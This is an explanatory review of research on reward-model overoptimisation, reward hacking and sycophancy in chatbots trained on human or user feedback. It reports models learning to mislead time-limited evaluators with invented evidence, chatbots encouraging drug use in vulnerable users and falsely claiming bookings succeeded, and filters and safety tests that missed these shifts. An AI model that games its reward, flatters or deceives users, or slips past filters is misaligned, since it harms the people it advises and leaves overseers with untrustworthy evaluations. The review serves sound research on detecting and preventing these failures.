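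Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the concern that some answers do not express a preference. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the wording. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

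Asking people the same question twice can help distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. If two people disagree and each repeats their own answer, they probably want different things, while someone who keeps changing their answer may have no settled view. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so correcting for random flips would not remove its effect.

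## What happens when learned approval is optimised, 2022–2026

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor target for training, because training changes the answers the reward model scores. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues saw Atari agents exploit frozen reward models. From 2022 on, researchers measured how far training can push a language model towards higher scores before its answers get worse, and whether the people who rate those answers notice.

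### Two ways to apply pressure

Best-of-N is the simpler method and does not change the language model. The language model writes N answers to the same question, and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Reinforcement learning does change it, by making high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2, so that training maximizes

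average score − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If P is the trained model's probability of giving an answer and Q is the original model's, the KL divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all answers. Developers add the penalty because the reward model learned from answers like the original model's and is less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a chatbot at first answers the household budget question correctly 90% of the time and gives the agreeable wrong answer 10% of the time. If training makes the two equally likely, the KL divergence is

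0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The unit is the nat. If the chatbot ends up always giving the agreeable answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats.

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a score of 0.7 for the agreeable answer and 0.6 for the correct one, the chatbot gives the agreeable answer 23% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94% of the time when λ is 0.02. A stronger penalty (a larger λ) reduces the shift towards the wrong answer but never reverses it.

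Best-of-N shifts the answers in the same direction. Sixteen draws from the original chatbot include at least one agreeable answer 81% of the time, and the program picks one whenever it appears. When no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and 10 nats for 60,000.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels for every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000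 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the gold scores of its answers.

The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

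- For best-of-N, the gain is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, the gain is d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises early on, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) and the whole gain is gone by d = 5 (25 nats). Best-of-N would need about 200 billion draws to reach 25 nats, but reinforcement learning has no such practical limit.

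Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, although proxies of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

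*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

### Knowing when to stop

If the gold score peaks and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the language model closer to the original, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

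*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a case in which the true reward depended on the path training took, as well as on how far the model moved from the original. The researchers periodically reset the penalty so that it measured distance from the current model instead of the original one. In theory, k rounds with penalty strength λ should lead to the same policy as a single round with strength λ/k, and the reward model's scores were about the same. But the true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

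Outside such experiments, a developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the true reward peaks. In a simplified model by Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. A developer can use this result to decide how much to raise the limit as data grows, but not where to set it initially, because that depends on how much the comparisons for one question reveal about another.

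Developers can also collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the gold score. Compared with a single run stopped at its peak gold score, four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4. They did not test the calculation's assumption that α and β stay the same from round to round.

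It also assumes that the new labels are right, which was true by definition in this experiment because the gold model set the standard. Real labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main thing their set-up leaves out. The gold model was trained on human choices, so if it overrated flattery, more flattery would have counted as an improvement.

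### Why selection finds the errors

Collecting many ratings of one answer averages out random errors, but picking the highest score among many answers does not. A high score can come from a good answer or a lucky error, and the winner usually has some of both. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Measured from the average, the expected quality of an answer is its score multiplied by

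variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. Its score will be about 4.58 above average, but half of that is error, so its quality is about 2.29 above average. The highest-quality answer would be about 3.24 above average in quality.

One remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the program uses their average. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same errors. In the example, the expected quality of the chosen answer would be:

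| Number of reward models | All errors independent | Half of the error variance shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.56 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 2.65 | 2.29 |

A developer can also score pessimistically, by taking the lowest score in the ensemble or subtracting points when its members' scores differ. This guards against answers that only one model overrates. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that pessimistic scoring also helped with jailbreaks, where the scores were spread out because evaluators had applied different criteria.

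Neither ensembles nor pessimism helps with the household budget. Five reward models trained on the same users' ratings would all score the agreeable answer higher, so it would also have the higher average and minimum scores. The models would disagree too little for a pessimistic penalty to matter. Training them on different users would not help either if those users overlook the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimism reduced overoptimisation, including one subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) similarly criticises ensembles and KL penalties for treating symptoms without explaining what goes wrong inside the reward model.

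Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length after the extra length stops helping readers. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors quality would keep rising with the reward model's score, only more slowly.

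### When rare errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of its size. Financial returns are a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

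Suppose the chance that an answer gets a false reward above t is t^(−1.5). Then one answer in a million gets a false reward above 10,000. If training raises that share to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by at least 10. The other 99.9% of answers are the same as before, so they are no more useful, and the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.006 nats.

Exploiting rarer errors takes even less KL divergence. Suppose one answer in a billion gets a false reward above a million. Raising its frequency to one in 100,000 again adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.00008 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors there are always policies with arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With normally distributed errors, exploiting larger errors takes more KL divergence, because large errors become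 rare so quickly.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats and gained a few hundredths of a point.

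This result seemed to conflict with the fall in gold scores in the earlier experiments. They had also proved that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Their likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality.

In their example, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within 1 point of average quality and is zero for all others, so the model is right on average at every level of quality. But an error of 6 points is only three standard deviations from zero, while a quality of 6 is six standard deviations above average and far rarer. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre answers, and selecting hard enough on score brings the average quality of the chosen answers back to where it started.

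A developer can rule out enormous errors by capping the reward, but a cap also hides real extremes, such as a trading program's largest losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty instead, replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty when rare answers become much more common. For the one-in-a-million answer above, one version of Rényi divergence gives 0.69 nats, compared with 0.006 for KL. In the paper's experiments, the proxy and gold scores stayed closer together than with a KL penalty. Its guarantees cover many heavy tails, such as one that shrinks like exp(−√t), but not the heavier tail in this example.

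### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A small error in a reward model can do as much harm as an enormous one if the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (AAAI 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied reward models that slightly confuse a situation's reward with its value, meaning the reward it can lead to later.

In one example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, which is worth, say, 100 points. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep going for the goal, which earns about 0.97 points per step.

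Now suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone +2 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Staying there then earns 2 points per step, while going for the goal earns only 1. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will therefore stay on the stepping stone forever and get a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues proved that this is not an accident of the numbers. They describe the learned reward, up to a change of scale, as

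(1 − b) × reward + b × value

For any fixed b above zero, the agent will get stuck in this way if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Comparisons can produce such a reward model. Someone comparing two clips of a robot will probably prefer the one where it moves towards the goal, even if it reaches the goal in neither. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. If they judge single steps by value instead, the method learns exactly the value function instead of the reward, even with unlimited data. Marklund and colleagues see this in an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to fetch a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

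They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might give points for each short success. A cured patient leaves and earns the program no more points, so the program could score highest by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

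The learned values are still useful to an agent that looks only one step ahead, such as TAMER, which would leave the stepping stone because the goal has a higher value. They cause harm when an agent adds them up over time as if they were rewards. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a choice model that scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the value of the state where it ends, so that a developer can learn rewards and values separately.

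The theorem about slight confusion covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit the real goal but can easily stay at a step on the way to it.

### Do people choose agreeable answers over correct ones?

All of these results take the evaluator's judgments as given. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined those judgments by predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They used 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which GPT-4 described by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about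 6 percentage points.

A direct test used 266 misconceptions, with prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model for Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the model's preference for agreement, because the agreeable replies gave arguments and the bare corrections did not. The model usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the agreeable replies, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

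Crowdworkers likewise usually chose the explained correction over the agreeable reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and found some false arguments convincing. Flattery cannot explain their mistakes, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

Optimising for learned approval made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others rarer. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and let the Claude 2 reward model choose the best. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose. When the replies came from an ordinary model, this method, called best-of-N, made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat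 the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were not its only source.

A more recent check suggests that the bias in human ratings is real but uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both how far a reply agreed with the user and whether the user was right. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

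| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them. They add that a reward model could still learn from a dataset full of valid claims that agreement is good in general.

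A small gap in the ratings can also have a large effect. In the budget example, the agreeable answer leads by only ten points, but strong optimisation makes the chatbot give it almost every time. The effect depends on which answers score highest, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones.

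Chatbots have remained sycophantic since Sharma and colleagues tested five of them in 2023. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. That increase comes from how developers deploy a chatbot, so better preference data alone may not remove it.

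### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at its task or only better at persuading evaluators. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

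The researchers trained two models for the reading task. One was trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other with a reward model that imitated people who had judged such arguments without a time limit. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

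The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. These evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more when they were right. They did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
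|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training, and the share of that model's wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

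The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

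The study's design partly explains the programming result, since the training rewarded programs for passing simple tests and the evaluators used simple tests too. The reading result is harder to dismiss, because both reward models came from human judgments. The time limit surely made the evaluators easier to mislead, as a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. But developers who need thousands of ratings also limit the time spent on each.

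This finding weakens early stopping as a safeguard. A developer who cannot observe the latent reward might ask people to rate new answers during training and stop when the ratings fall. In these experiments people's approval rose, so the developer would have continued training.

The models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the percentages should not be applied to 2026 models. Current models answer far more questions of this kind correctly, so they have fewer wrong answers to defend. But people now also give them work that takes an expert a day or more, and ten minutes is much less adequate for checking such work than for checking a short program.

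## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions, 2024–2026

Paid evaluators usually follow instructions and judge answers to other people's questions. Developers can also collect reactions from a chatbot's own users for free, and training on these could help the chatbot adapt to what each person wants. But users are judging advice about their own lives, often before they know how it turned out, and their messages contain clues about how to please them.

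### Simulated users with a weakness

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how training on user feedback might change a chatbot's behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations as those users might. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. They used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from individual examples labelled good or bad, because a thumbs-up button does not produce pairs of answers to compare.

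They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
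| Politics | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At the start, the chatbot behaved well in almost everything except some advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to reward such replies. In the advice setting, for example, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The experiment therefore cannot show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, but it provides better evidence of what happens when very few would.

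### Two users in a hundred

In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users were vulnerable. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else proper advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

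The reactions of 98% of users need not affect the replies that the other 2% receive if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while the rest approve of encouragement 5% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. If the chatbot had to give everyone the same kind of reply, sound advice would win, with an average approval of 79.0% against 6.7%. But a chatbot that tailors its replies gets 80.2% by encouraging the vulnerable users and advising the others.

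In the Pell Grant example, low-income students lost out because the reward model could not distinguish them from others, whereas here the minority is harmed because the chatbot can identify its members. Paid evaluators are harder to exploit in this way because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share.

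Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 100 random conversations would expect only two to involve a vulnerable user, and has a 13% chance of finding none. Williams and colleagues ran their models through standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, including tests from Sharma and colleagues. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had been vulnerable. When 2% had been, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

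### Remedies that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the models scored better on the standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one based on a written set of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to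 visit New York in such weather. The filter did not remove these conversations.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to produce it from borderline conversations that had passed. The filter acts as a second evaluator, so training on replies that please the user and pass the filter favours those the filter wrongly lets through. Similarly, picking the reply that a reward model scores highest out of many favours replies that the model scores too highly.

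Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The model had not written out reasoning during training, so nobody had rewarded these justifications directly. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

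### Hearts for Meta AI

Meta could run the experiment with real users. People who use its chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more Love reactions.

Of the reactions considered, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down, hearts had the strongest link with whether new users were still active in their second week, after allowing for how much they had used the chatbot on their first day. This does not show that replies that get hearts bring people back, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

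Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. A random million would include about 1,000, so the researchers deliberately over-represented them and built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example contained a reply and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most good replies get no heart either. (Cobot's falling reward had already shown that silence can come from satisfied users.)

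The resulting reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

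| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

These are large relative changes in a rare event. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,097 with the moderate version and about 1,280 with the other. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to almost 19%.

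The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators, so the fall suggests that annotators would have liked the new replies less. Users may have disagreed. Safety scores also fell by similar amounts in both versions.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average reply, so the reward model gave farewells high scores. These scores predicted hearts correctly, but users were probably thanking the chatbot for the help that came before the farewell.

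Suppose that 4 in 1,000 users leave a heart at the end of a conversation, whatever the last reply says, and 1 in 1,000 leave one in the middle. If the chatbot says goodbye only at the end, farewells will get hearts four times as often as other replies, but saying goodbye sooner would not increase the number of hearts. The reward model's input included the earlier conversation, so it might have learned this, but the original chatbot presumably seldom said goodbye at the wrong moment, which would have left few examples to learn from.

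A chatbot can generate the missing examples during training. The aggressive version replied "Bye!" each time one user sent gibberish. In another conversation, a heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be much of what people want.

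A correlation of 0.95 did not make the reward model a safe training target, partly because it was measured on chatbots that had not been trained to raise the predicted score. Still, the predictions did not fail badly, since users did give more hearts. The bigger problem was that hearts are an incomplete measure of a good reply. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request. Predicting hearts more accurately would not help if users themselves reward a cheerful error or dislike a proper refusal.

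Han and colleagues limited the damage by giving hearts a lower weight. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, which should allow farewells where users expect them and discourage them elsewhere. The word "bye" is easy to count, but they admit that subtler changes are harder to spot because users, rather than researchers, decide which replies get a heart.

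### The GPT-4o update

Six weeks before Meta's study appeared, OpenAI had trouble with a similar signal in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

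OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but had also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

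OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

The household budget can show how two changes that are harmless alone might do harm together. Suppose the main signal scores the correct answer 0.02 above the agreeable one, while the thumbs data score the agreeable answer 0.1 higher. The numbers below are the correct answer's lead in the combined score:

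| | Main signal's lead 0.02 | Main signal's lead cut to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on thumbs data | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 12% weight on thumbs data | 0.0056 | −0.0032 |

The agreeable answer scores higher than the correct one only when both changes are made. OpenAI has not published the real weights or said how much each change contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how close this example is to what happened.

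Before the company released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery, a flattering version will score better on such measures, so the A/B tests could not serve as an independent check on the new training signal.

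Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

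OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, might let volunteers try some updates early, and would publish the known limitations of each update.

The first account also included a promise to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help in the household budget case, because many users will have changed their minds about the agreeable answer by the time the rent is due. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never connects the missed rent with the chatbot's advice may stay satisfied for years.

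### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

A company can also train a model on the reactions of people it hopes to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the 20 preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the simulated audience said about each message.

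They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, and its verdicts mostly matched human ones on a sample of 100. For the second method, the results were:

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Win rate against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Win rate against the untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
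| | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Win rate against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell.

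The paper's best-known figures are easy to misread. Its abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama, the first trained with the simpler method and the second with the other. The "increase in sales" is a 56.3% win rate in head-to-head contests, not a 6.3% rise in the amount sold. The election figures also combine results from different models.

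Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story said at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so an invented detail could make a message more appealing without being penalized. Real customers can return a watch case, and El and Zou note that real people might punish fabrication in ways their simulation did not.

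### How agreeable advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with users and how this affects them. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, was published in *Science*.

The researchers first compared replies from 11 models, made by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with human replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice. Most of the human replies were top-voted answers on Reddit. A language model sorted the replies, and the researchers counted only those that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. Among these, 39% of the human replies approved, and the models approved 48 percentage points more often on average.

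The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and press reports differ on whether this means per cent or percentage points. For the advice data, the figure of 48 is in percentage points. In a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, the 11 models' approval rates range from 77% to 94% and average about 87%. That average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high, so reading the figure as a relative increase understates the gap.

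The gap is large partly because the measure excludes neutral replies and those that approved only by implication, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, nine of the 11 models still approved explicitly more often than people did, but the differences were smaller. The contrast in disapproval is clearer. In the preprint's counts, people openly disapproved in about 19% of all their replies, and the models in 2% to 7%.

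The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In one case a visitor had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate of 0% on these posts results from how the researchers selected them and does not measure how often an ordinary person would side with the writer.

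Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants chatted with an AI model for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or wrong.

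The table shows how far the supportive replies moved people's average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical ones:

| | First scenario experiment | Second scenario experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones. The supportive model in the live chats rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, which may partly explain its effect.

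People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, so a thumbs-up button would have recorded these replies as an improvement. They also trusted the supportive model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

Neither a less friendly tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-written significantly weakened the effect on people's judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

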